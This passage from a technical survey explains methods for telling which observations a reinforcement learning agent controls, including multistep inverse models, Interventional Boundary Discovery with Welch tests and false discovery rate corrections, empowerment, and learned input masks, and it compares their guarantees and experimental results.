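An inverse dynamics model instead predicts an action from the observations before and after it. If the arm's elbow has bent, the action was probably a torque at the elbow, whereas a change in the daylight doesn't help identify the action. Researchers usually train the model together with an encoder, a network that compresses each observation, hoping it will keep what the agent controls and discard the rest. Unlike a mask, an encoder can work on camera images, where no single pixel corresponds to a joint angle.

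Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced a model of the environment in which such claims can be proved, the exogenous block Markov decision process. Their example is an agent walking past a pond with a camera. Its position is the endogenous state s, which responds to its actions. The ducks, the ripples and the sunlight make up the exogenous state e, which does not. The two parts evolve separately:

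P(s', e' | s, e, a) = P(s' | s, a) P(e' | e)

The "block" assumption is that no two combinations of s and e can produce the same image, so each image contains enough information to recover both. The exogenous part may be arbitrarily large and may have patterns over time, but it must not affect s. The model therefore excludes wind that pushes the agent off the path.

Bayes' rule shows why an inverse model can ignore the ducks. If x and x' are the images before and after the action, the probability of the action given both images is proportional to

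π(a | x) P(s' | s, a) P(e' | e) P(x' | s', e')

where π is the policy. The last two factors do not contain a, so they cancel when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. What remains is the policy and the endogenous dynamics. If the policy ignores e, the best prediction of the action depends only on s and s'. But if the agent slows down to watch the ducks, e enters through π(a | x), and an encoder trained to predict the action will keep the ducks.

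### Why one step is too short

Even with a suitable policy, a representation trained to predict the action between consecutive observations can discard information that the agent controls. For example, suppose an agent can move forward, move back or stay on a ring of six positions, and opposite positions share a label, so that 1 and 4 are A, 2 and 5 are B, and 3 and 6 are C. A move from A to B is always forward, a move from A to C is always back, and A followed by A means that the agent stayed. The same pattern holds from B and C, so consecutive labels are enough to predict every action. The training objective therefore gives no incentive to separate position 1 from position 4, although the agent can choose between them.

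Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, saw this happen on a real robot. Their arm moved at random among the positions of a three-by-three grid for six hours, in front of a television, flashing lights and toy drinking birds. A one-step inverse model ignored the distractions but merged the three positions of the middle row, as the theory predicts. A second network could read the arm's true position from the one-step model's encoding 86.75% of the time, compared with 99.83% for their own method, AC-State, which looks more than one step ahead, and 20.82% for an autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them.

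### Predictive Path Elimination

Efroni and colleagues avoid the problem by predicting a whole sequence of actions. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, builds up a list of action sequences, or paths, that lead to different endogenous states. It starts with an empty path and extends the list one time step at a time:

1. It extends every path on the list by every possible action.
2. It resets the environment, draws one of the extended paths uniformly at random, executes it without reacting to what the camera shows, and records the final image. It repeats this many times.
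3. It trains a classifier to infer from the final image which path the agent took.
4. It compares the probabilities that the classifier gives to each pair of paths. If they are nearly equal on average, it deletes one path of the pair.

On an open grid, for example, "right, then up" and "up, then right" end in the same cell. The classifier cannot tell from the final image which path the agent took, so it gives them equal probabilities and the algorithm keeps only one. If two paths end in different cells, the classifier can tell them apart. The ducks make no difference, because their positions have the same distribution whichever path the agent takes. Efroni and colleagues stress that this independence holds for predetermined sequences of actions but not for arbitrary policies. If an agent reacted to the ducks, its path would depend on their positions.

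With high probability, the algorithm finds a path to every reachable endogenous state within a number of episodes of order

S²A²H ln(|F| S A H / δ)

where S is the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, |F| the number of classifiers under consideration and δ the permitted probability of failure. The number of exogenous states does not appear. A larger pond could still require a richer set of classifiers, but |F| enters only through its logarithm.

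The guarantee requires almost deterministic dynamics. The endogenous transition probabilities may differ from those of a deterministic system by at most 1/(4SH), summed over outcomes. With S = 100 states and episodes of H = 20 steps, an action may have an unexpected result at most about once in 16,000 attempts. Efroni and colleagues describe near-deterministic dynamics as common in robotics, but a gripper that slips once in a thousand attempts would exceed that limit.

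In experiments with Path Elimination, the agent had to find the correct sequence of actions for a combination lock with ten possible actions at each step. Its observations also contained random bits that changed over time. Path Elimination solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, while an algorithm based on one-step inverse dynamics solved none of them within 500,000 episodes. In a grid world with drifting coloured ellipses over the image, Path Elimination stopped confusing paths to different states after 200,000 episodes per time step.

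### AC-State and its repair

Resetting a robot to the same starting state after every attempt is often impractical. Lamb and colleagues designed AC-State for one continuous run. For a randomly chosen number of steps k, up to a maximum K, it minimises

−ln P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k)

where f is an encoder that assigns each image one of a finite number of labels. The model predicts only the first action on the way from one image to the other. Among the encoders that minimise this loss, AC-State is meant to select the one with the fewest labels. Without that second requirement, an encoder that gave every image its own label would do equally well.

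Looking further ahead separates the opposite positions in the ring. In two steps, an agent that starts at position 2 can reach position 4 only by moving forward twice, and position 1 only by moving back once and staying once. If it ends at position 1, its first action was not forward. An encoder that gives 1 and 4 different labels therefore predicts the first action better than one that merges them.

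Lamb and colleagues prove that, when the number of states is finite and the dynamics are deterministic, no encoder with coarser labels does as well as the true endogenous states. The theorem also requires that the policy ignore the exogenous part and visit every state, and that the agent be able to get from any state to any other within D steps. It doesn't cover the robot arm from the first section, because the arm's angles and velocities are continuous.

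*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The proof relies on finding, for any two states, a common starting point from which the agent can reach both in the same number of steps, and it assumes that D steps are always enough. Consider a junction with two loops. One action leads to state A, then B, then back to the junction, and the other leads to state C and straight back. The longest trip between two states takes three steps, so D is 3. But an agent starting from the junction could be in either B or C only after four steps, depending on which loop it takes first, and not after one, two or three. With K set to 3, AC-State can therefore merge B and C without making its predictions any less accurate.

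Levine and colleagues prove that 2D² + D steps (21 here) always suffice if a common starting point exists. They also construct environments in which AC-State fails for any K below roughly D²/2, so in the worst case K must grow quadratically with D.

Sometimes no number of steps is enough. Suppose that both loops contain two states before they return to the junction. The first action determines the loop, and after the agent returns to the junction that action no longer matters. AC-State therefore needs only three labels: the junction, one loop and the other loop. These labels do not show whether the agent's next step will take it back to the junction. To repair this, Levine and colleagues add a second loss, which penalises an encoder if the current label and action do not predict the next label:

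−ln P(f(x_{t+1}) | f(x_t), a_t)

This loss is high with three labels, because a step from inside a loop only sometimes leads to the junction, but it can reach zero with five. The combined method is called ACDF, and any encoder that minimises its loss is provably correct if K is large enough. On a maze whose states recur only at regular intervals, ACDF succeeded in 19 of 20 training runs and AC-State in one. Both succeeded in all 20 runs on an ordinary maze.

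Lamb and colleagues illustrate the one-step problem with a ring of six positions where the agent cannot stay still, so every action takes it from an odd position to an even one or the reverse. Whether the position is odd or even therefore alternates at every step, whatever the agent does. Merging opposite positions discards only this alternation, so the merged labels are correct under the definition of the exogenous block model. The same reasoning does not apply to the robot arm, because a wall could stop it from moving.

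Levine and colleagues call the failures of AC-State "edge cases". K = D is sufficient if the agent can stay put in at least one state. Recent work has moved much further from the proven conditions. Byrd and colleagues use an inverse dynamics loss to separate the controllable part of their world model from the rest. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains a one-step inverse model on continuous states and actions. It acknowledges that the theorems cover neither and cites them only as motivation. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) applies the underlying model of the environment to another problem, analysing systems that infer unlabelled actions from video.

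### Learning from one uninterrupted run

Neither AC-State nor ACDF comes with a bound on the amount of data it needs. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) provides one for STEEL, an algorithm that needs no resets. STEEL repeats a fixed sequence of actions. Since the endogenous dynamics are deterministic, the agent must eventually enter a cycle and return to the same endogenous states at regular intervals. The background keeps changing in the meantime, so if the algorithm waits long enough between samples, it obtains images of the same endogenous state against nearly independent backgrounds.

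To decide whether two points in the cycle are the same state, STEEL tries to train a classifier that separates their images. If no classifier succeeds, it treats them as one state. It then plans a new sequence that is certain to include an untried transition, and continues until it has mapped the whole system. The number of steps grows at most polynomially with the number of endogenous states and linearly with the time it takes for the exogenous part to become nearly independent of its past. The user has to supply an upper limit for that time, which would be very long if the background changed with the seasons.

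STEEL found the correct states and transitions in every test run, but it was slow. On a display of nine mazes, only one of which the agent controlled, it needed about 41 million steps. Levine and colleagues note that AC-State and ACDF took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps on the same task, without a guarantee. STEEL has the advantage on tasks that random actions rarely solve. On a 40-step combination lock, a random policy has about a one in 10¹² chance of getting from the first state to the last, but STEEL mapped it in fewer than ten million steps.

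They also describe a method, ExoRL, that is closer to observation selection. It receives d separate variables and determines which k of them depend on the actions. The amount of data it needs is polynomial in 2^k and the logarithm of d, so adding distractors increases it far less than adding controllable variables. A hundred times as many distractors on the robot arm would raise ln d only from 4.0 to 8.5.

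### Where the actions come from

Liu and colleagues treat methods for the exogenous block model as passive because, they say, these methods compute their selection signal "from observational trajectories", but Path Elimination does not fit that description. Its classifier makes predictions, as a passive method might, but the algorithm draws action sequences uniformly at random in advance and executes them regardless of what the camera shows. This sets the actions by intervention, written do(a) in Pearl's notation, so a hidden cause cannot influence them.

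The basic version of AC-State also collects its data with uniformly random actions. In a more elaborate version, the agent plans routes to rarely visited states, but the first action of each route is random, and the model learns to predict only that action. STEEL uses planned rather than random actions, designed so that, with high probability, they do not depend on the exogenous part. The guarantees of all three algorithms depend on the experiments they run.

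The source of the actions therefore matters more than the choice between predicting actions and testing for effects. Conditional mutual information identifies causes if the actions are random or depend only on a fully recorded state plus independent noise. An inverse model lacks this guarantee when it is trained on the log of a controller that reacts to its surroundings. If the arm's controller pushes harder in bright light, the light sensor's reading helps to predict the torque, so the encoder will keep that reading.

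## Randomising the actions and testing each dimension

An engineer who can override the controller can randomise its actions instead of relying on past actions having been random enough. Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), a method by Liu and colleagues, selects observation dimensions this way. It runs the machine under two policies, one of which chooses every action at random, and keeps the dimensions that behave differently under the two.

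IBD estimates which dimensions are controllable, including those that actions affect only after a delay. Liu and colleagues call this set the agent's causal sphere of influence. It includes a lamp that the robot can switch on, even if the task doesn't require the lamp.

### The procedure

IBD has six steps, with these default settings:

1. Run 80 baseline trajectories of 200 steps each under a probe policy. The default probe sends sinusoidal actions with weak feedback from the observation and needs no training.
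2. Run another 80 trajectories of the same length from the same distribution of starting states, drawing each action uniformly at random from the permitted range.
3. Summarise each dimension in each trajectory by its mean absolute change over h steps, for h = 1, 5 and 10.
4. For each dimension and each h, compare the 80 baseline summaries with the 80 random ones in a Welch t-test.
5. Multiply the smallest of the three p-values by three (with a maximum of 1), which gives one p-value per dimension.
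6. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values at a level of 0.05. The dimensions that pass get a one in the mask and the others a zero.

For a dimension o, the summary in step 3 is

Δₕ = (1/K) Σ |o((r + 1)h) − o(rh)|, with r running from 0 to K − 1

where K is 200/h. It averages 200 changes for h = 1, 40 for h = 5 and 20 for h = 10. Because it uses absolute changes, movements in opposite directions do not cancel. A torque that pushes the fingertip left in some positions and right in others still increases the average movement.

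The Welch test divides the difference between the two means by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/80 + s₂²/80)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the means of the summaries in the two branches, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances, which need not be equal. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true means were the same. Each trajectory contributes one value to each test. Successive steps within a trajectory resemble each other, so treating all 16,000 steps per branch as independent would make chance differences look significant.

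The two branches use 2 × 80 × 200 = 32,000 steps, which take two to three minutes in simulation on one processor core. The statistics account for less than a second of that, and the method uses no neural network. Training a policy for 300,000 steps takes about 27 minutes on the same kind of core. An engineer can compute the mask once and reuse it for every later training run on the same machine. The mask does not show which component of the action affects which dimension, because the random branch varies all components at once.

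### Correcting for many tests

Testing fifty distractors at a threshold of 0.05 would admit an average of 2.5 by chance, and testing each at three values of h would admit more. Step 5 is a Bonferroni correction for the three values of h. For example, a dimension with p-values of 0.02, 0.004 and 0.3 has a combined p-value of 3 × 0.004 = 0.012.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of kept dimensions that do not belong. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and keeps the dimensions with the first k p-values.

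The guarantee depends on how the p-values are related. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, prove that it holds for a certain kind of positive dependence as well as for independent tests. For other kinds of dependence they give a more conservative version, which divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. With five dimensions the divisor is 2.28:

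| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0219 |

Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four dimensions and Benjamini–Yekutieli keeps three. A Bonferroni correction across dimensions would apply the strictest limit, 0.01, to every p-value and keep only two. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, a dimension can pass with a p-value above its own limit. If the third and fourth p-values were 0.035 and 0.038, the third would exceed its limit of 0.03, but the procedure would still keep that dimension because the fourth is below its limit of 0.04.

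On the robot arm with fifty-six inputs, suppose the six real measurements have the six smallest p-values. The weakest measurement then needs a p-value of at most 0.05 × 6/56 = 0.0054, or 0.0018 before the correction for the three values of h. With 80 trajectories per branch, the two means must differ by about half a standard deviation to meet this threshold. At a false discovery rate of 5%, roughly every third mask would still include one distractor.

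### Why a confounded baseline does no harm

The baseline policy may react to a hidden cause, such as the time of day, that links the arm's torques to the light sensor. But IBD compares the sensor's readings between two sets of trajectories, rather than with the actions, and the experimenter decides which policy runs in each trajectory.

For an exogenous dimension D, therefore,

P(D | baseline policy) = P(D | random policy) = P(D)

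Replacing the policy changes the correlation between D and the actions, but not the distribution of D. In the earlier Gaussian construction, the distractor's variance is 1.1 under both policies. Liu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the selected set is the same whether or not hidden causes act on the baseline. Their proof uses the fact that drawing actions at random breaks the link from the hidden cause to the action in the random branch. The link can remain in the baseline branch because it affects only the joint distribution of D and the actions, which the test does not use.

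The same reasoning applies to the effects of elapsed time. A sensor that warms up during every episode, for example, follows the same curve in both branches because all trajectories start from a reset and last 200 steps.

Good control hid the heating's effect from a passive ranking, but it makes the effect easier to find here because the room temperature would vary far more under random heating than under the controller. The weather would vary equally in both branches.

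The choice of policy must not share a hidden cause with the observations. If an engineer ran all the baseline trajectories in the morning and all the random ones in the afternoon, the light sensor's readings would differ between the two sets, and the mask would include the sensor. A simulator avoids this by resetting everything, including the distractors, to the same distribution. On a physical machine, the engineer could toss a coin before each trajectory to decide which policy to run.

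### The assumptions, and effects that escape the test

Liu and colleagues state four assumptions:

- **Decomposability.** Each dimension either responds to the actions or is wholly exogenous, with no mixtures.
- **Control of the actions.** The experimenter can override the agent's actions during the probe. On hardware this calls for a protocol that keeps the exploration safe.
- **Stationarity.** The causal structure stays the same while the probe runs.
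- **Faithfulness and sensitivity.** If an action affects a dimension, the distribution of that dimension changes, and the chosen summary registers the change for at least one tested h.

The last assumption is the hardest to check, because it depends on the pair of policies as well as on the machine. Suppose the baseline policy also drew its actions uniformly at random. Every dimension would then have the same distribution in both branches, and the mask would probably be empty, even though the arm was moving constantly. The test detects only differences between the two policies' effects, so it can miss a dimension that the actions do affect. Liu and colleagues prove that a causal path leads to a detectable difference if faithfulness and sensitivity hold, but the proof also requires the two policies to affect the dimension differently.

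For example, a cart might move one unit forwards or backwards at each step, depending on the action. The baseline policy pushes it forwards for ten steps, then backwards for ten, and so on, while the random policy tosses a coin at each step. For h = 1, the mean absolute change is 1 under both policies, so the test detects no difference. For h = 10, it is 10 under the baseline and 2.46 on average under the random policy, because random steps mostly cancel out. The cart's position passes the test only because IBD also measures changes over longer spans.

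Another reason for testing several values of h, according to Liu and colleagues, is that an effect passing through k variables may not appear until h is at least k. Their guarantee therefore covers only causal paths of up to ten steps. The limit is less sharp in practice because h is the span of each measured change, not the time since a particular action. The random policy acts throughout the trajectory, so an effect with a delay of fifty steps could still alter one-step changes from step fifty onwards. An effect that takes more than 200 steps to arrive cannot show up. A gradual effect, such as the slow warming of a large tank, may also be missed if it is small over ten steps compared with the ordinary fluctuations.

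Like the data for Seitzer and colleagues' measure, the probe also has to include states in which the actions matter.

### Weak effects and shifts in level

To test the first assumption, Liu and colleagues added six dimensions to each of two simulated walking and running tasks that respond to the actions only in part:

next x = α × (response to state and action) + (1 − α) × (independent drift)

The experiment used ten values of α with three random seeds per task, alongside twenty purely exogenous distractors. At α = 0 the new dimensions are exogenous, and IBD correctly rejected them all. By about α = 0.05 it detected all six on both tasks. At every value of α, at least 92% of the dimensions it kept were correct.

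They describe this as an influence of about 5% of the variance, but α is a weight. If the response and the drift were independent with equal variances, a weight of 0.05 would account for only about 0.3% of the variance. The summary probably makes the weak response easier to detect than that figure suggests, because it measures step-to-step changes, to which slow drift contributes little. A binary mask then passes on the whole dimension, including the drift.

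Measuring only changes in a reading can miss an action that shifts the reading's average level but not its fluctuations. For example, a gauge might read two degrees higher under one policy but fluctuate just as much. Liu and colleagues built six dimensions of this kind into three tasks. Using the standard summary, they detected none of them on the robot arm, 3% on the walker and 7% on the cheetah, a running robot. When they also tested each trajectory's mean value, applying one Benjamini–Hochberg correction across both families of tests, they detected every constructed dimension in every run.

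Testing the mean level alone would not have been enough, because it misses many dimensions that respond through their movements. The table gives the F1 score of the whole mask:

| Task | Changes only | Mean level only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.639 | 0.715 | 0.948 |
| Walker | 0.816 | 0.488 | 0.932 |
| Cheetah | 0.845 | 0.695 | 0.967 |

The second statistic also helped on tasks without constructed dimensions. It raised recall from 0.773 to 0.880 on a hopping robot and from 0.875 to 0.950 on the walker. On the cheetah, where changes alone already found every real dimension, it lowered precision by a few points. Liu and colleagues recommend using both statistics whenever the engineer does not know how each measurement is produced, although their main results use changes alone.

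### More false discoveries than promised

The nominal false discovery rate of 5% did not hold up in a test with distractors that could share a hidden cause with the actions. Over sixty runs, covering three tasks, five seeds and four combinations of links from the hidden cause, distractors made up 8.7% of the kept dimensions on average. Liu and colleagues reanalysed the same trajectories with the stricter correction. They also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions where the Welch test compares means:

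| Test and correction | False discovery rate | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch, Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.087 | 0.975 | 0.942 |
| Welch, Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.000 | 0.954 | 0.975 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.054 | 0.969 | 0.956 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0.007 | 0.938 | 0.963 |

With the Welch test and the stricter correction, no distractor entered any of the sixty masks, and recall fell by only 0.021. With fifty-six dimensions, the correction makes every p-value limit 4.6 times stricter, so the small loss is a little surprising. Most real dimensions evidently responded so strongly that their p-values were far below both limits.

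Liu and colleagues argue that the excess comes from dependence among the p-values, because many distractors imitate real joint readings. That explanation is doubtful, because two independent signals can have the same variance and rhythm. Changing only the two-sample test also lowered the rate to 0.054, so the Welch test's approximations may account for part of the excess. Under either explanation, an engineer who cannot tolerate a distractor in the mask has good reason to use the stricter correction. Liu and colleagues kept the weaker correction as their default so that all the main results would use one configuration. They did not report a test combining the stricter correction with the mean-level statistic.

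### No trained policy needed

Liu and colleagues tested whether IBD needs a competent policy as its probe, since an engineer whose agent cannot learn until the distractors are removed would not have one. They compared the untrained sinusoidal probe with policies trained for 10,000 to 160,000 steps. On the cheetah and the robot arm, the mask was equally accurate for every amount of training. On the walker, the untrained probe reached an F1 score of 0.94, and a policy trained for 80,000 steps reached 0.90.

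They suggest that a trained walker settles into a narrow range of movements and so visits fewer states. With only three seeds per setting, the walker's result is weak evidence that training does harm, but training showed no benefit on any of the three tasks. Training for 80,000 steps would also have used two and a half times as many resources as the probe.

### Earlier experiments with the agent's own actions

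IBD belongs to a longer line of research on how an agent can find out what it controls. Psychologists use the term contingency awareness for recognising that some events depend on one's own actions. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, turned this idea into a test on pixels. After a given history of play, a pixel belongs to the contingent region if two different joystick actions would give it different colours in the next image.

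An Atari emulator can save a game and reload it, so an experimenter can try different actions from exactly the same situation. Everything else, including any hidden cause, is identical in each trial. Since the games are deterministic, a single difference in colour between trials proves that the action had an effect, without a statistical test. Few physical machines can be returned to an exact earlier state, which is why IBD has to compare distributions over many trajectories.

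For games that the agent cannot reload, Bellemare and colleagues trained a model of how each pixel changes and marked a pixel as contingent if the predictions for two actions differed by more than a threshold. The best threshold depended on the game, and was 0.1 for Space Invaders and 10 for Beam Rider. A significance level, such as the one in IBD, means the same thing on every task. Their contingent region, however, can follow a character across the screen, whereas a fixed mask would have to keep every pixel the character might reach.

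Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an inverse dynamics model on the agent's ordinary play instead of running an experiment. An attention mechanism shows which part of the screen the network relies on, which is often where the character is. Rewarding the agent for taking the character to new places raised its score in the game Montezuma's Revenge from 13 to 6,635. Like other inverse models trained on such data, the network may also attend to anything the policy reacts to.

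Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it later senses. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity from actions to later sensor readings,

E = max I(A; S′)

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If an agent's four possible moves lead reliably to four different cells, its empowerment is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. In a corner where two of the moves leave it in place, only three outcomes remain, and the value drops to ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The maximum makes empowerment a measure of potential influence. It therefore reflects the heating's power to change the room temperature, even when good control hides that power in the log.

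Liu and colleagues object that empowerment gives one number for the whole observation and does not show which dimensions respond. But the definition in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a matrix that selects which components of the future state count, so it can be narrowed to a single dimension. Empowerment would then be zero exactly when no sequence of actions could change that dimension's distribution, so a positive value would place the dimension in the sphere of influence. Computing this value requires estimating how strongly the actions can affect the dimension, whereas IBD only has to reject the hypothesis that the two policies affect it equally.

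The causal action influence of Seitzer and colleagues lies between the two approaches. *CAIMAN* (2025) uses it to encourage exploration in robots that walk and move objects, and calls it "a conceptual lower bound on empowerment". It is a lower bound because it measures the information carried by one chosen distribution of actions, while empowerment is the maximum over all distributions.

The link between empowerment and causal discovery depends on whether an agent's actions count as interventions. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) set out three conditions for an ideal intervention: the variables it targets must not cause it, it must influence them directly, and it must affect later variables only through them. They argue that deliberate actions often meet these conditions. An action drawn uniformly at random meets the first condition by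 design.

Xu and Triesch (2025), in *From Kicking to Causality*, simulated a classic experiment in which an infant learns that kicking one leg moves a toy mobile overhead. They rewarded the agent according to a Causal Action Influence Score, the 1-Wasserstein distance between p(h | a), the distribution of what the agent sees after action a, and p(h), the same distribution averaged over all its actions. This distance is how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. When they shook the mobile with a random force, rewards based on how much it moved became useless because it was always moving. The agent that used the influence score still learned to move the attached limb.

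Xu and Triesch call the random force a confounder, but it is independent of the agent's actions, so the experiment tests resistance to noise. A hidden cause that also influenced the actions would be a harder test, because p(h | a) describes what follows an action the agent happened to choose. In the first Gaussian example, the distractor would give an action of 2 a score of at least 1.6, even though the action does not affect the distractor. If the actions were drawn at random, the score would be zero.

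## Letting the reward decide, and whether controllable means needed

IBD, inverse models and conditional mutual information with the action all measure what an agent controls, without using the reward. Senapati and Hanna skip the separate selection step. They build the mask into the agent's network and train it together with the policy, so an input should keep its weight only if it helps the agent earn reward. Their method aims to find what the task needs, which is usually what a designer wants to know.

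### One trainable weight per input

Each input xᵢ gets one extra parameter φᵢ, and the network receives the product

σ(φᵢ) xᵢ, where σ(φ) = 1/(1 + exp(−φ))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. Every φᵢ starts at zero, so every input starts with a weight of one half. The weights change during training but do not depend on the current state. The masked inputs go to the actor network, which chooses the actions, and the critic network, which predicts the return. For the robot arm with fifty-six inputs, the method would add fifty-six parameters to networks that typically have tens of thousands.

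Gradient descent adjusts φᵢ along with the other parameters. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss L for a single observation is

∂L/∂φᵢ = σ(φᵢ)(1 − σ(φᵢ)) × xᵢ × ∂L/∂(σ(φᵢ)xᵢ)

If a smaller weight would reduce the loss, φᵢ falls. The factor σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 at the start but about 0.01 when the weight reaches 0.01 or 0.99, so the weights move slowly near 0 or 1. This keeps a finished mask stable but also makes early mistakes slow to correct. A steeper sigmoid gives a sharper mask, but Senapati and Hanna warn that too steep a curve can make the gradients vanish, which leads to unstable training and confident but wrong masks.

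Any benefit from the mask must come from easier learning, because the first layer could compute the same thing without it by shrinking the coefficients of an unwanted input. Each input feeds every unit in that layer, often a few hundred, and an ordinary network has to shrink all those coefficients separately, while the mask scales them all with one number. Senapati and Hanna's analysis of linear regression also suggests that the benefit comes from easier learning.

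Only one of the two losses should train a given mask. The critic's loss measures its errors in predicting the return, while the actor's loss measures how poorly the current policy chooses. Senapati and Hanna found that training was stable when either loss alone trained the mask, and that separate masks for the actor and the critic worked about equally well. When both losses trained one shared mask, its weights degenerated and the returns fell almost to zero. Senapati and Hanna infer that the two losses pull the weights in conflicting directions.

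### Twelve tasks with forty distractors

Senapati and Hanna tested the mask on twelve tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including walking, swimming, spinning an object and reaching with the two-joint arm. They added forty distractors to each task. Twenty are noise, drawn afresh at every step from a fixed range. The other twenty are linear functions of the action,

x = Wa + b

where a is the action, and W and b are random numbers that stay fixed throughout training. These inputs echo what the agent does but influence neither the reward nor the real state.

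They used three standard learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3 and PPO, with ten random seeds each. SAC and TD3 trained for a million steps and PPO for three million. An oracle agent received only the real inputs, and another agent received all the inputs without a mask. Averaged over the twelve tasks, the unmasked agent did consistently worse than the oracle under all three algorithms, and the learned mask closed much of the gap.

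Part of that gap for SAC and TD3 may come from how Senapati and Hanna measured performance. They evaluated these agents with newly drawn values of W and b, so an agent that had learned to rely on an echo of its actions would receive a different echo. A low score could mean that the distractors slowed learning or that the policy failed to cope with the change. The PPO results are more informative because those scores come from the training episodes, and the unmasked agent fell behind there too.

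They also compared the mask with two more elaborate methods. Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), which works backwards from the causes of the reward, came close to the learned mask on the cheetah and walker tasks, where its inventors had tested it, but fell well behind over all twelve tasks. MaDi (Grooten et al., 2023) computes a new mask from each observation and trains it with the critic's loss. It matched the fixed mask under TD3 and did worse under SAC. But the test favoured the fixed mask, because the same forty inputs were irrelevant at every step. MaDi's inventors developed it for camera images, where a fixed mask cannot follow a distraction that moves from one pixel to another.

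The learned masks were clearest where the agent performed well. On the reaching arm, all but two of the weights ended close to 0 or 1. On the harder six-link swimmer task, the weights stayed blurred, although the needed inputs still ranked above the distractors. The masks were also sharper with SAC than with PPO on a task where a one-legged robot has to stand. Sharp masks and good performance could be correlated because the mask helps the agent, or because an agent that earns little reward has little information with which to train a mask.

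In a smaller experiment, Senapati and Hanna measured the critic's accuracy directly. They built an environment with one real input and twenty distractors, and calculated the correct value of each action in twenty states. Over twenty random seeds, the masked network's estimates were significantly closer to those values in most of the states.

### Relevant to reward is not the same as needed

In Senapati and Hanna's experiments, half of the distractors respond to the action, so controllability and relevance come apart. Wang, Du and colleagues had built *Denoised MDPs* around this distinction. Their example of opening a curtain to let in sunlight covers all four combinations:

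| | Affects the sunlight in the room | Does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the curtain changes it | the curtain's position | a bird that takes fright |
| Opening the curtain does not change it | the weather | a distant plane |

They conclude that the person needs only the top left cell. That is right in the curtain example, but the table sorts quantities by whether they affect the reward, not by whether they affect the choice of action. For a sailor, the wind belongs in the same cell as the weather does here, yet the sailor needs to know it.

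Liu, Huang and colleagues developed IFactor partly as a reply. They argue that a policy needs every variable that influences present or future reward, whether or not the agent controls it. This rule is safe, since it keeps variables like the wind, but it can keep too much. In the curtain example, it keeps the weather, which the person can ignore.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the model in *Denoised MDPs* is more precise than the table. It divides the world into a part x, which is used to train the policy, and a part y, which is discarded. The agent's actions must not affect y, y must not affect x, and the total reward must be the sum of a term for x and a term for y. The wind moves the boat, so it cannot be in y. A traffic light does not move the car, but the penalty for running a red light depends on both the light and the car's position, so the reward cannot be split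 into a separate term for each. The light must therefore also be in x, even though the driver does not control it.

In one of Wang, Du and colleagues' own tasks, for example, an image-based version of the reaching arm, the target appears at a random place and the arm cannot move it. Following the table would mean discarding the target, but the model has to keep it in x because the reward depends on the distance between arm and target. The researchers report consistently good performance across their tasks, including this one.

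Their other tests cover uncontrollable inputs that affect the reward but hardly affect the best action. In one, the brightness of a background video disturbs a sensor reading that the simulator uses to compute the reward. Their method averaged 563 over three tasks, compared with 212 for Dreamer, a world model that does not separate signal from noise. Without distractors, Dreamer did slightly better, with 849 against 801.

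Learning the correct division is harder when the parts of the world interact. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried *Denoised MDPs* on a robot block-stacking task. The gripper can move some blocks that the task does not need, so the method put almost all the variables in one component and discarded them. On the walker, it discarded some of the key joint angles and velocities. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) also reports moderate performance and high variance for the method with distractions.

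IFactor's evidence on whether a policy needs uncontrollable inputs is less direct than its argument. Liu, Huang and colleagues sorted the variables their model had learned into four groups and trained separate policies on different combinations of them. The task was to turn a television screen green by pressing a button with a robot arm. The best policy used both the controllable and uncontrollable groups that were relevant to reward, and a policy that used only the controllable one did worse.

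Their definition of controllable, however, covers only effects that occur within one step. On a cart with a pole balanced on it, their method classified the cart's position as controllable but the pole's angle as uncontrollable, because a push affects the pole one step later. The method may have classified the robot's button as uncontrollable for the same reason, since the button moves only once the arm has reached it. The experiment therefore shows that a policy needs more than the immediate effects of its actions, but does not clearly show that it needs anything its actions never affect.

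### What each method would keep

The wind makes a better test than the curtain's weather, because the sailor both needs it and cannot change it. The table gives the result each method aims for on a sailing boat, assuming it estimates everything correctly:

| | Controllable and needed: the boat's heading | Controllable, not needed: the wake | Uncontrollable but needed: the wind | Neither: a passing plane |
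|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | keeps | keeps | drops | drops |
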